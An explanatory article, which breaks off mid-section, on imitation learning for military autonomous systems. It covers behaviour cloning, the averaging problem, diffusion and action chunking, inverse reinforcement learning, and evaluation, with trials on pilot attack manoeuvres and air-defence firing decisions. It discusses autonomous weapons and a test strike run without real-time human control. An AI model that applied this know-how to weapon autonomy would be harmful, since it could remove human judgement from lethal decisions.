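# Imitation learning from human operators in military autonomous systems: how it works and where it fails

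## Teaching a machine by a soldier's example

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine on recordings of what people did. To make a truck drive itself, for example, engineers record a person driving instead of trying to write down how driving works. They then fit a computer program to the recording until the program produces roughly the action that person would have taken. Armed forces, defence laboratories and companies use or propose these methods for ground vehicles, drones, simulated enemy pilots and software that advises commanders.

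Suppose a soldier drives a small, unarmed all-terrain vehicle carrying water and batteries from a depot to a forward position. Cameras record the track ahead, and other instruments record the steering angle and the pressure on the throttle and brake. Each fraction of a second, the recording pairs the view ahead with the driver's action. A recording like this, used as training data, is called a demonstration. After enough trips, engineers adjust a neural network until its output for each recorded view is close to what the driver did. The trained network is a policy, a rule that turns what a system observes into an action, and it can drive the vehicle without a driver. The simplest version of imitation learning, which treats the whole task as predicting the driver's next action, is called behaviour cloning.

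The start-up Scout AI operates all-terrain vehicles on an American military base to train a model named Fury, according to the news site OODA Loop's summary of a TechCrunch reporter's visit. Fury is a vision-language-action model, which Scout designed to perceive its surroundings, interpret plain language and issue motor commands to vehicles, according to Defense One (2025). Nominal, a software supplier, says in a customer story (in effect an advertisement) that Scout's operators go back over a test and note what they were thinking, so that the system "can learn to think like them". Scout also trains Fury on other staff's criticism of the vehicle's behaviour, so the model does not learn by imitation alone.

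A vehicle can copy a human driver without learning to drive. Army Times' *Robot truck convoys?* (2021) describes an Army programme at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in which one manned truck typically leads nine unmanned ones. The lead truck drops electronic breadcrumbs and the others follow them. The followers had covered at least 2,000 unmanned miles this way, but they could not stop at a stop sign or make a left turn on their own, so they needed a human in front to choose the path. A policy trained on human driving has to produce its own actions, even for views that no driver recorded. This is the reason for wanting such a policy, but it is also the main source of trouble.

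The system will encounter situations that differ from those in its training data, a gap called distribution shift. For example, the demonstrations may come from dry autumn tracks, while the delivery takes place in a February thaw. Weather, terrain, equipment and the enemy can all cause this gap (external shift). The policy can also cause it through its own errors (self-induced shift), as when a small steering error puts the vehicle half a metre off line, facing a ditch that does not appear in the careful drivers' recordings. Further errors may follow.

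BAE Systems ran into changed conditions when it fitted driving software from the company Forterra to a tracked armoured carrier. A car slows for a turn, but a heavy tracked vehicle needs power because one track runs backwards. The software had no provision for that, as a BAE vice president admits in Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (2026). He did not present the software as a copy of human drivers, but a policy trained only on people driving trucks would also slow for the turn without adding the power needed.

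### Control, tactics and judgement

An operator might teach a machine control, tactics and judgement. Control means handling the machine, such as steering, braking or holding an altitude. Tactics means choosing where to move and when to break off. Judgement means deciding whether to act at all, and against whom, when rules do not settle the matter.

A driver on a supply run exercises control when she keeps the wheels out of the ruts. She uses tactics when she leaves the road for the treeline because she dislikes the open ground ahead. If a man then steps out and waves, he may be a wounded friend, a farmer or bait, and deciding what to do about him takes judgement, even though her vehicle is unarmed.

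Aviation safety has its own version of the distinction, and none of the elements of judgement described there are visible in a steering angle. OGHFA's briefing note *Pilot judgment and expertise* reproduces Jensen's 1995 definition of judgement, which includes working out which information is relevant, weighing the risk of each alternative and being willing to carry out a suitable one in time. The choice may be to do nothing, and "suitable" means consistent with the norms of society.

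Success at one of these levels does not show success at the next, because demonstrations leave out decisions made before the recording starts. By the time the soldier starts the engine, somebody else has decided that the delivery is worth the risk, and probably which road to take. The recording holds only the steering that followed, so a policy can reproduce the steering very well without learning how to make those decisions. A hundred faultless deliveries are therefore good evidence of control on those tracks and in that weather. They are weak evidence of tactics if a human picked every route, and no evidence of judgement if nobody ever stepped out of the trees.

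Companies tend to blur these levels. The press text in ASDNews' *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract* (2025) credits Fury with "human-like judgment in real time", but the passage is about a camera-only driving system, which involves control and perhaps some tactics. In a funding announcement, Scout AI (2026) also promised to turn a commander's intent into coordinated action across mixed fleets, and OODA Loop reports that the company plans to begin with logistics and move soon to autonomous weapons. Skill at driving over rough ground is not evidence that the system is ready for that step. The company has already staged a test strike on an unarmed truck, and Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes the strike as running without real-time human intervention.

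DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, left the decision to fire to a human operator when it sent four ground vehicles to hunt a simulated enemy at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The vehicles moved and detected the enemy autonomously, and handled a fair share of the tactics. But they "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", the agency's technical adviser said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

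### Why militaries want it

The most urgent motive is that a remotely driven vehicle needs a radio link to its operator, and an enemy can cut it. AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Even when the link works, video takes a lot of bandwidth and the transmission can give the vehicle away, as a Forterra executive points out in Dnes.bg's *Новият план на Пентагона* (*The Pentagon's New Plan*). His company sells the alternative, so he has an interest in saying this, but both problems follow from the physics of radio. He suggests short commands, similar to text messages, or pre-programmed routes, both of which require a vehicle that can steer itself between messages.

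People are also scarce. A long-haul convoy can take up to 17 hours, according to Army Times. On US bases, soldiers often leave training to drive troops or haul supplies, which the Army hopes to end with the self-driving trials described in El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases*. Nearer the front, the concern is casualties. New Atlas' *US Army backs stealthy robotic trucks to transform military logistics* describes a planned cargo truck without a cab, cheap enough to risk on carrying ammunition and fuel under fire. Experts are scarcer than drivers. Flight instructors who should be teaching pilots spend their time steering simulated enemy aircraft by hand because the software flies them badly, according to *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* by Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) at FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. A model that imitated an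 expert well could fly these aircraft in every simulator at once.

These reasons support autonomy of some kind, but the argument for imitation in particular is that experts often cannot explain how they do what they do. Sammut, a computer scientist who worked on cloning pilots' skills, gives the example of container cranes, which swing heavy loads on a rope between dock and ship. Some operators do far better than others, and better than automated systems, yet cannot explain their skill. *Using Machine Learning to Understand Operator's Skill* makes the same point about complex machines in general, and its abstract refers to skills that operators can demonstrate but often cannot completely describe. Recording operators at work is an obvious way to capture such skills.

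Imitation learning can copy what an operator does without needing the reasons for it. This is a strong argument for using it in control tasks such as driving a crane, where nobody needs the driver to justify his timing. The argument is weaker for higher-level decisions. An officer who orders a strike may well have to give reasons, so imitation learning is less obviously the right method there.

### Rules and rewards, the two alternatives

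The older way to make a machine behave like an expert is to interview the expert and program the answers. In *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) describe the usual process for a simulated fighter pilot. Developers question specialists, build a conceptual model, and turn it into a script such as a decision tree. The work is slow, and essential knowledge can be lost at each step. In one of their sample rules, the aircraft jinks (swerves) if an enemy is close and in pursuit. Someone must then define "close", along with the terms in every other rule. The resulting behaviour is often predictable, and Strand and colleagues observe that trainee pilots find and exploit the script's weaknesses when they should be practising.

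One large advantage of hand-written rules is that people can read them. An engineer can check the script before the aircraft flies and afterwards find the line that caused a particular action. In a neural network, the rationale for an action is only implicit in the weights.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert, using trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Strand and colleagues used it to teach a simulated wingman to hold formation. At every step the program received a score between 0 and 1, which was higher when it flew closer to its assigned point beside the lead aircraft. Early in training the two aircraft sometimes flew away from each other indefinitely, so the researchers ended any run in which the score stayed near zero for three minutes of simulated time.

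Learning by trial and error is cheap in a simulator but expensive with a loaded truck. It also takes an enormous amount of practice; the abstract of *A Comparison of Behavior Cloning Methods in Developing Interactive Opposing-Force Agents* describes training data amounting in many cases to centuries. Somebody also has to write the reward. A reward based on distance from a point in the sky takes one line, but it is hard to know how to begin writing one for whether the driver should have stopped for the man by the trees.

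Imitation learning needs neither hand-written rules nor a reward function, because the policy learns from recorded states and the actions drivers took in them. The policy therefore has to extrapolate in situations the drivers never encountered or when it needs an action they never took.

### ALVINN and "Learning to Fly"

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built a road-following network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), with funding from the Office of Naval Research and DARPA. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which was trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images and steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Half an hour of training brought it roughly level with software that Pomerleau's colleagues had spent many months programming. He then trained the network on a person's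 driving. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that after about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had never encountered. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and so never shows the network how to get back there. A long straight stretch could also make the network "forget" how to handle curves. To teach recovery, Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven steps left and seven right, and corrected the steering direction for each, which gave him 14 extra examples from every real one. He also kept a store of 200 recent road scenes so that a monotonous stretch could not crowd out the rest. At forks, the early network could waver between the two branches, and Pomerleau planned to add separate software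 with a map to choose the turn, rather than have the network learn that choice from the driver.

Learning from pilots came next. For *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) modified a flight simulator to log what people did at the controls. Bain and Sammut (2001) describe the work in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing, and produced about 90,000 logged events. A program called C4.5 condensed the logs into decision trees, which are branching chains of if-then tests. Each of the seven stages of the flight had four trees, one each for elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. The researchers built a separate autopilot from each pilot's logs because the pilots flew the plan differently. These clones could fly more smoothly than the pilots themselves, since the program pruned away many of the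 pilots' lapses and corrections. But Bain and Sammut concede that a clone "can fail entirely" outside the range of the recordings. They blame the absence of goals, because the rules tied situations to actions without representing what the actions were for. The researchers had supplied the flight plan, and hand-written code decided when one stage ended and the next began. Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, later had the program learn both goal settings and the control skill to reach them, and could reuse the learnt manoeuvres on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. The 1992 simulator also logged an event only when the pilot moved a control, so a pilot who checked the instruments and rightly left the stick alone produced no data.

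## How behaviour cloning turns recordings into a policy

To clone an operator's behaviour, engineers record demonstrations, discard the poor ones, choose which measurements the policy will receive, fit the policy to the remaining data and test it. The demonstrations can be short. In *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots*, Guevarra, Das and colleagues used 12.5 minutes of flying to clone expert pilots and build an automatic tutor for students. The pilots flew straight and level in a simulator for 25 trials of 30 seconds each. The target heading changed between trials, by up to 30 degrees either side of the starting heading, to vary the recordings. The policy learned from these recordings to set the pitch and roll of the control yoke.

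### Recording, cleaning and choosing the inputs

Each recorded action has to be matched to what the operator could observe at that moment. This takes care because, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a robot's sensors run at different rates and with different delays. Suppose the camera on a supply vehicle lags by a quarter of a second. At 20 miles per hour, the vehicle covers just over two metres in that time, so the log pairs each turn of the wheel with a view from two metres further back. A policy fitted to those pairs would turn two metres too early on a vehicle whose camera had no lag.

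Engineers also have to decide what to record as the action. In *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy*, Fujita, Ichiwara and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm through a remote control device and logged the device's joint angles instead of the arm's. The arm's angles would have mixed the operator's intended movements with errors caused by bending under load and slack in the gears.

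The next step is to clean the recordings, because the usual training objective treats mistakes and skilled actions alike. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that people give noisy and imperfect examples, and that a robot trained directly on them learns to imitate the mistakes. *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning* (Freitas, Camacho and Silva, 2023) tested how much data to discard. Twenty-five amateurs, some of them complete beginners, flew three aerobatic manoeuvres in a flight simulator, about 150 to 160 times each. The researchers scored every attempt on measures such as how closely the loop followed a circle and how far the aircraft strayed from its heading. They then trained separate policies on all the attempts and on the best 90, 75 and 60 per cent.

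For the Immelmann, a half loop upwards followed by a half roll, training on the best 75 per cent of examples gave the best policy. Cutting to 60 per cent left fewer than 100 examples and made the flying worse. For the half Cuban eight, the policy trained on the best 60 per cent scored highest, but it would start the manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots, although 140 was fast enough. Freitas and colleagues ran each policy only five times, so the rankings are rough. Still, strict cleaning has a clear drawback, because it removes variety along with errors.

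The choice of inputs limits what the policy can learn. Freitas and colleagues gave their policies readings such as pitch, bank and angle of attack over a window of 15 time steps. They trained no throttle control, because every volunteer had flown at full throttle. A history of readings matters most when something is moving. In a second experiment, Fujita and colleagues had the robot grasp a small object that travelled back and forth. A policy that received only the latest observation could not detect the object's direction. Giving it ten observations raised its success rate, but each decision then took 0.36 seconds on the robot's own computer, and the robot needed a new command every 0.1 seconds. More inputs also give the network more chances to rely on something that accompanied the operator's decision but did not cause it.

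### The objective

Once the data are ready, fitting the policy means solving one minimisation problem:

π̂ = arg min over π of (1/N) Σ L(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the i-th recorded observation, aᵢ is the action the operator took at that moment, and N is the number of recorded pairs. π is a candidate policy, and π(sᵢ) is the action it outputs for sᵢ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the operator's action. Σ adds up the losses over all N pairs, and dividing by N gives the average. "Arg min" means the candidate with the smallest average loss, and the hat on π̂ marks it as an estimate of the operator's policy. With a neural network, each possible setting of the weights is a candidate, and training searches among them by adjusting the weights in small steps.

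This formula does not measure whether the supplies arrived. A steering error on an empty plain and the same error beside a ravine add the same amount to the average. The formula also does not guarantee that any candidate can match the operator. Theorists usually assume that one can, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes this assumption for most of its analysis. The assumption fails in the field whenever the operator used information that the policy does not receive, such as a radio warning.

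Engineers must also choose L. Squared error is the usual choice for a policy that outputs a single number, such as a steering angle:

L = (π(s) − a)²

An error of 1 degree costs 1, and an error of 10 degrees costs 100. Log loss is for policies that output probabilities:

L = −ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the operator's action a on observation s, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. It suits choices such as braking or not braking, which have no sensible halfway point.

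*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that squared error is the log loss that results from assuming a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. An engineer who picks squared error is therefore assuming that each situation has one central action, with the operators' choices scattered symmetrically around it. That assumption is often reasonable but sometimes badly wrong.

### The averaging problem

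Suppose a burnt-out lorry blocks the middle of a wide track. Half the drivers steer 10 degrees to the left of it and half steer 10 degrees to the right, from the same spot and with the same view. Call left −10 and right +10, and let x be the angle that the policy outputs. The average squared error is

½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100

This is smallest when x is 0, so the best policy by this measure drives straight into the lorry, with an average loss of 100. A policy that always passes safely on the left matches half the drivers exactly and differs from the other half by 20 degrees, so its average loss is 200, twice that of the policy that crashes.

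More recordings do not help, because minimising squared error always leads the policy to the mean of the recorded actions. An uneven split only moves that mean. If 70 per cent of drivers go left, the policy steers 4 degrees left and may still hit the lorry.

This failure occurs on real robots. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of a robot pushing a block around an obstacle, half to each side, and the cloned policy pushed the block straight into the obstacle. Fujita and colleagues measured how often this happens, using a robot trained to reach past an obstacle for a plastic bottle from 48 demonstrations split evenly between left and right. A network with a single output per joint made averaging errors in 7.0 per cent of 200 trials, which was only a small part of its failures.

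Averaging is rarer in practice than the squared-error formula implies, because two recorded views are almost never identical. One driver was slightly further left, or the light was different, and a flexible network can learn to go left from one view and right from the other. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Much Ado About Noising* for their results on 28 standard robot-learning benchmarks. When they gave squared-error policies the same modern network designs as more elaborate policies, the elaborate ones did clearly better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. But in a constructed example with two correct actions for the same observation, the squared-error policy did output an action midway between them. A convoy route where dozens of drivers pass the same wreck at the same point would be closer to that example than most laboratory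 tasks are.

### Distributions, diffusion and action chunks

The direct remedy is for the policy to output a distribution over actions and then pick one action from it. A mixture-density policy outputs several bell curves, each with a centre, a width and a weight. For the blocked track, it could put half the weight near −10 and half near +10, with almost nothing at 0. The vehicle then draws one of the two and follows it. Fujita and colleagues used mixture outputs to cut averaging errors to between 0 and 2.5 per cent.

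Training a mixture with log loss can centre one of its curves exactly on a recorded action and shrink the curve's width towards zero. The probability density there then grows without limit and the loss falls towards minus infinity, though the policy has learned nothing useful. Fujita and colleagues avoided this with a different loss, which compares cumulative probabilities and so stays finite. The mixture's weights can also change rapidly from one moment to the next when the policy is in use. This sometimes made the team's robot arm vibrate, much as Pomerleau's early network wavered at forks in the road. Smoothing the changes reduced the vibration but made the robot too slow to catch a moving object.

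Diffusion policies represent the distribution less directly. During training, engineers add random noise to a recorded sequence of actions, and the network learns to predict that noise, given the noisy sequence and the current observation. In use, the policy starts with pure noise and removes it over several steps to produce a sequence of actions. Different starting noise can in principle lead to different actions, so some runs should pass the lorry on the left and others on the right.

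In practice, a diffusion policy may come to favour one of two equally good manoeuvres. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* on Push-T, a task in which a robot turns a T-shaped block to a target position. The block started facing exactly the wrong way, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good, and every batch of training data balanced the two directions. Each of the ten policies they trained still came to favour one direction, which it chose in 97.6 per cent of runs on average. The favoured direction differed between policies trained on the same data. According to Zhang and colleagues, noisy versions of the two manoeuvres look alike, so the network learns a blurred response to them and small chance differences in training tip it towards one. Matching similar noise to similar actions during training made the less favoured direction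 6 to nearly 15 times more common in three simulated tasks. Even so, on Push-T the improved network responded to the difference between the two directions less than half as strongly as an ideal one would.

Always passing on the left is much better than hitting the lorry, but it becomes a problem when the left side is blocked, because the policy has not retained the ability to pass on the right, as half the operators did in their demonstrations.

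The collapse also helps to explain a puzzling result from Pan and colleagues, who worked with flow policies, a close relative of diffusion policies. They drew 64 actions from a policy and had the robot perform the average, which should fail badly if the policy kept both options open. Success on Push-T fell only from 97 to 95 per cent, because all the sampled actions went the same way. They conclude that these policies do better on precise tasks because they refine an action in steps after training with added noise, not because they can represent several options. A simpler policy that used two refinement steps and did not represent a distribution performed about as well.

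Diffusion also needs data and computing power. After training on the 48 bottle demonstrations, Fujita and colleagues' diffusion policy succeeded in about 45 per cent of trials, and in 20 per cent the robot never started moving. Their own method succeeded in about 70 per cent. The diffusion policy also ran too slowly on the robot's computer, so they ran it on a desktop machine with a powerful graphics card. They were comparing their own method with rivals, and the gap might narrow with more data. But a small drone that has to fly without a radio link must run its policy on board, so it could not rely on a desktop computer.

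With action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions instead of one, such as the next ten steering commands, and the vehicle carries out some or all of them before the policy predicts again. A vehicle that has begun to pass on the left is then less likely to switch sides halfway. Pan and colleagues found that chunk length affected performance strongly and consistently, unlike the choice between squared error and a distribution. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument for chunking, which concerns how copying errors grow.

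Predicting actions in chunks slows the policy's reactions. At 20 miles per hour, a one-second chunk commits the vehicle to about nine metres of track, and a person may step out in that time. Some systems predict overlapping chunks and blend them, but blending delays the response. When Fujita and colleagues used blending with the moving object, success fell from 53 to 45 per cent.

### Vision-language-action models

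The methods described so far start with an untrained network, but a vision-language-action model, such as Scout AI's Fury, starts with networks already trained on very large collections of images and text. One of these, CLIP, learned to match pictures with their captions, so it can recognise many kinds of object that are not labelled in any robot data set. Engineers connect an image network to a language model, so the system can use both the camera view and a written instruction, and add an output for motor commands. OpenVLA, which Gao and colleagues describe, combines two pretrained image networks, one trained to link pictures with words and the other useful for fine spatial detail.

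The second stage is behaviour cloning. Engineers train the combined model on demonstrations, often from many different robots, and then tune it on recordings from the machine it will control. Earlier models typically divided each control's range into small intervals and predicted the right interval as a language model predicts the next word. More recent ones often use diffusion or flow to produce continuous commands. Both kinds are trained to match the recorded action. When Pan and colleagues tuned the pretrained model π0 on 130 benchmark tasks, training with plain squared error worked nearly as well as training with flow. Both methods succeeded in more than 92 per cent of attempts on three of the four groups of tasks, and in 78 and 82 per cent on the fourth.

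Pretraining can reduce how much a small military data set has to cover. If the model already recognises bridges, ditches and people, a few dozen drives do not need to include every kind of bridge. The model may also follow instructions worded differently from any the drivers used.

But photographs and captions do not contain throttle positions. Gao and colleagues give the example that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it. An image may leave friction and weight uncertain, and a movement that suits one machine may be impossible for another. A model that can recognise mud still needs recordings, or some other source of experience, to learn how a loaded vehicle behaves in it. Public images are also likely to include few thermal-camera views, camouflage or decoys, so pretraining probably helps least with sights peculiar to war. The text may include books on tactics, but only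 the demonstrations connect a tactical idea to what a particular vehicle should do at a particular treeline, and if no driver ever left the road, they contain no example of when to do so.

### Copying goals instead of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to copy what the operator was trying to achieve. It looks for a reward under which good behaviour would resemble the operator's, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward. Gorton and colleagues give a common form:

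R(s, a) = wᵀφ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of measurable features of taking action a in situation s, such as minutes spent or minutes exposed to view. The list w holds a weight for each feature, and wᵀφ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Engineers choose the features and try to infer the weights from the demonstrations.

Learning the expert's goals is attractive when the machine differs from the one in the recordings. A driver's goals may carry over from a light truck to a heavy tracked carrier even though the right throttle movements do not. Gorton and colleagues add that the expert's actions are not always the best way to reach the expert's own goals.

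However, many different goals fit the same behaviour. Suppose a driver can reach the forward position by road in 10 minutes, 6 of them in the open, or along the treeline in 15 minutes, 1 of them in the open. She chooses the treeline. If each minute of travel adds a penalty of 1 point and each minute in the open adds a further e points, the road's total is 10 + 6e and the treeline's is 15 + e. The treeline has the lower penalty whenever e is greater than 1, so her choice is consistent with an e of 2 or of 20.

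Both rewards matched the recording perfectly, but they lead to different choices when a flood lengthens the treeline route to 60 minutes. With e at 2, the total penalty is 22 for the road and 62 for the treeline, so the vehicle takes the road. With e at 20, the penalty is 130 for the road and 80 for the treeline, so the vehicle spends an hour on the treeline route, even though somebody may need its supplies urgently.

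The ambiguity extends beyond the size of the weights. The driver may have wanted shade for an overheating engine, a goal the engineers left off their list. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since it makes every choice equally good. A thousand more recordings of the same choice would not narrow the range of possible explanations, but recordings of other trade-offs would, for example a day when the treeline took 30 minutes and she chose the road. Asking her would also help.

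### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to test a policy is to hold back some recordings from training, feed the policy the recorded observations and compare its outputs with what the operator did. This is an open-loop test because the policy's actions do not affect what it observes next. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the vehicle, in a simulator or on the ground, and each action changes the next observation.

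A policy can get a good open-loop score and still make a fatal mistake. A ten-minute drive logged ten times a second gives 6,000 pairs of observation and action. If the driver brakes for three seconds because a man steps into the road, only 30 of those pairs show braking. A policy that never brakes but copies everything else agrees with the driver 99.5 per cent of the time.

The score can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose the driver in a held-back recording went left at the blocked track. A policy that passes safely on the right differs from her steering angle by 20 degrees and has a squared error of 400, while a policy that hits the lorry has a squared error of only 100.

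The most general weakness of an open-loop test is that it puts the vehicle back on the operator's path at every step. If a policy steers slightly wide, its next view still comes from the middle of the track, whereas in real driving it would come from nearer the ditch. Pan and colleagues saw the effect of this in policies that had the same error on held-back recordings but completed the task at different rates. They found a better guide to task completion by pushing the robot slightly off the recorded path and checking whether the policy's output still resembled what the expert did nearby.

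Guevarra and colleagues judged their cloned pilot in closed loop, by its average heading error over ten simulated flights towards random headings. Freitas and colleagues went further and had their policies fly a short aerobatic display. A hand-written program chose the order of the manoeuvres, and the simulator's own autopilot flew the straight stretches between them. The aircraft completed the display with some drift in heading. Open-loop tests remain useful for catching bad policies early, since they are fast and cannot hurt anyone. But only a closed-loop test can show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes, and a simulated test can show this only for the terrain, vehicle and opponents programmed into it.

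## What military trials of imitation have shown

Defence researchers have tried imitation learning on attack manoeuvres, air combat tactics and missile launches, in simulators or against simulated targets. Several of these projects aim to give trainees a more realistic opponent, not to put the policy in a weapon. Their success is weak evidence that a policy is ready for the field, because a training opponent can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in an armed drone.

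### Copying a pilot's control inputs

In a pop-up attack, a pilot climbs steeply to engage a target and then descends quickly to avoid return fire. In *Autonomous Pop-Up Attack Maneuver Using Imitation Learning*, Dantas (2024) trained a policy on 30 recordings of one Brazilian Air Force pilot flying this attack in a simulator. The policy was a long short-term memory network, which carries information forward from earlier moments in a sequence. It predicted the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle inputs from readings such as the aircraft's position, attitude, acceleration and distance from the target.

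The main measure was R², which compares the policy's errors with those of a very crude rival:

R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

The top sum adds up the squared differences between the pilot's recorded inputs, aᵢ, and the policy's predictions, âᵢ. The bottom sum does the same for a policy that always outputs the pilot's average input, ā. A score of 1 means the policy copies the pilot perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always outputting the average. Dantas's best policy scored 0.73 on test flights, so its squared error was 27 per cent of the constant policy's. Its typical error was therefore about half (√0.27 ≈ 0.52) the pilot's typical departure from the average.

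Dantas concludes that the model replicates the manoeuvre accurately. But the score comes from an open-loop test, and starting the climb a second late might ruin the attack while barely changing the score. The inputs included latitude and longitude, so the policy may also have learned to climb at a particular location. Because one pilot flew all 30 attacks, the score doesn't show how much the policy learned the manoeuvre and how much it learned that pilot's habits. Dantas plans to add other pilots. The study tested only control, because the target and manoeuvre were chosen before recording began.

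A policy that has learned to control one aircraft may handle another badly. *On the Efficiency of Transfer Learning in a Fighter Pilot Behavior Modelling*, a master's thesis at KTH in Stockholm, examined how much retraining such a change requires. It first used behaviour cloning to train a policy to imitate a human pilot flying a jet in Virtual BattleSpace 3, a military combat simulator. It then replaced the simulator's flight model with one that responded very differently to the same inputs, and compared a policy trained from scratch with one that started from the policy trained on the old flight model. Both received increasing amounts of data, and the pretrained policy needed less of it to adapt. The thesis's summary does not include the size of this reduction or whether the comparison was open-loop or closed-loop.

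Recordings of pilots are scarce and expensive, so any way to use fewer of them would be valuable. *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology* proposes training first on a freely available simulator of a similar aircraft, then tuning on a small amount of real pilot data. In *Deep learning with limited data*, Luotsinen, Kamrani and colleagues (2021) at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) included cloning fighter pilots' behaviour among three case studies of training with simulated or generated data. They found the approach promising, but the gap in realism between synthetic and real data often limited performance.

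### When to fire, and with how many missiles

*Data-Driven Behavior Modeling of an Army Ground-Based Air Defense System (AGBADS)* (Burger, Schadd and de Reus, 2022), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, modelled the decisions of crews operating NASAMS, a system that launches missiles at aircraft from the ground. These decisions have little to do with handling a machine. The data came from Joint Project Optic Windmill, a 2021 European air-defence exercise in which real crews used simulated weapons against simulated aircraft. The logs held 543 launches, which the researchers grouped into 317 salvos. They took snapshots of the situation starting up to ten minutes before each salvo, which gave them 5,537 examples.

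Each snapshot described the target's distance, altitude, speed and rate of approach, and the number of aircraft flying with it. The models had to use this information to predict how long the crew would wait before firing, how many missiles it would fire and which launcher it would use. The exercise scenario fixed the launchers' positions, so the models did not have to choose them.

Burger and colleagues trained three kinds of model for each decision: a single decision tree, a random forest, which averages the answers of many trees, and XGBoost, which also combines many trees. A person can read the single tree, but the other two are hard to read. The researchers put all the snapshots of each target into either the training set or the test set, so no model could score well by recognising a target from its training data.

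| Decision | Simple guess | Single decision tree | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until firing (average error) | 120 seconds | 70 seconds | 30 seconds (XGBoost) |
| Number of missiles (average error) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.67 (random forest) |
| Which launcher (correct answers) | 35% | 46% | 54% (random forest) |

The simple guess was the average for the first two decisions and the launcher nearest the target for the third. The gain over this guess was by far the largest for timing. Even so, a jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 7.5 kilometres in 30 seconds. Burger and colleagues call the timing error reasonable because the system's main targets, helicopters and aeroplanes, do not fly at extreme speeds. Using a readable model also reduced accuracy most for timing, where the single tree's error was more than twice the best model's. For the number of missiles, the readable tree did almost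 as well as the best model.

The missile count is harder to interpret. Crews sometimes fired once and waited to see whether they had hit before deciding whether to fire again. To capture this, the researchers counted all shots at the same group of aircraft within 1,000 seconds as one salvo. A salvo of two can therefore mean that the crew launched two missiles together or that it launched a second after the first missed, which are different decisions. No model could have reliably predicted the second case from a snapshot taken before the first launch.

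The launcher score may understate the best model's performance because it measures agreement with the crew. The model disagreed with the crew almost half the time, but some of its choices may have been just as suitable, such as passing the wrecked lorry on the other side.

These models could not learn whether to fire, because every snapshot in the data came from an engagement that ended with a launch. The logs must have covered aircraft that the crews watched and left alone, but the models were not given those cases. Given an airliner that no crew would shoot at, the timing model would still output a number of seconds. It learned only the tactics to use after someone else had decided to fire, and the test was open-loop.

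Burger and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Real operators may consider the weather or a senior commander's strategy, and they see a radar estimate of a position, while the logs record the position itself. They may also behave differently when the target is a real aircraft. The researchers therefore want more validation before anyone uses the models to advise crews in combat.

The researchers' more immediate proposal was a tool for reviewing exercises that would flag where a trainee fired much earlier or later than the model predicted. This use is sensible if the instructor remembers that the model represents what crews usually did in 2021. The researchers did not check whether those crews made good choices, so a trainee who departs from the model may have made a mistake or may have noticed something those crews missed.

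### Opponents for pilots in training

A simulated enemy used for training has to fight as a real adversary would, following recognisable doctrine, or trainees will prepare for the wrong opponent. Even one that wins every fight may therefore be a poor training partner. Researchers at FFI worried that reinforcement learning would produce simulated pilots that tried to win at any cost, so Gorton, Asprusten and Bråthen (2023) tried imitation in *Imitation learning for modelling air combat behaviour*. They recorded demonstrations from small programs they had written to fly the desired tactics, rather than from professional pilots.

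Their simulator controlled aircraft through behaviour transition networks, which are flow charts that connect actions, such as flying towards a target, to conditions, such as having the target within missile range. These charts do not map each observation directly to an action, so behaviour cloning did not suit them. The researchers used an evolutionary method instead. A computer generated 128 flow charts, flew each one in the simulator and scored how closely the flight matched the demonstration. It then combined and altered the best charts to make the next 128, and repeated this until the researchers judged the result good enough.

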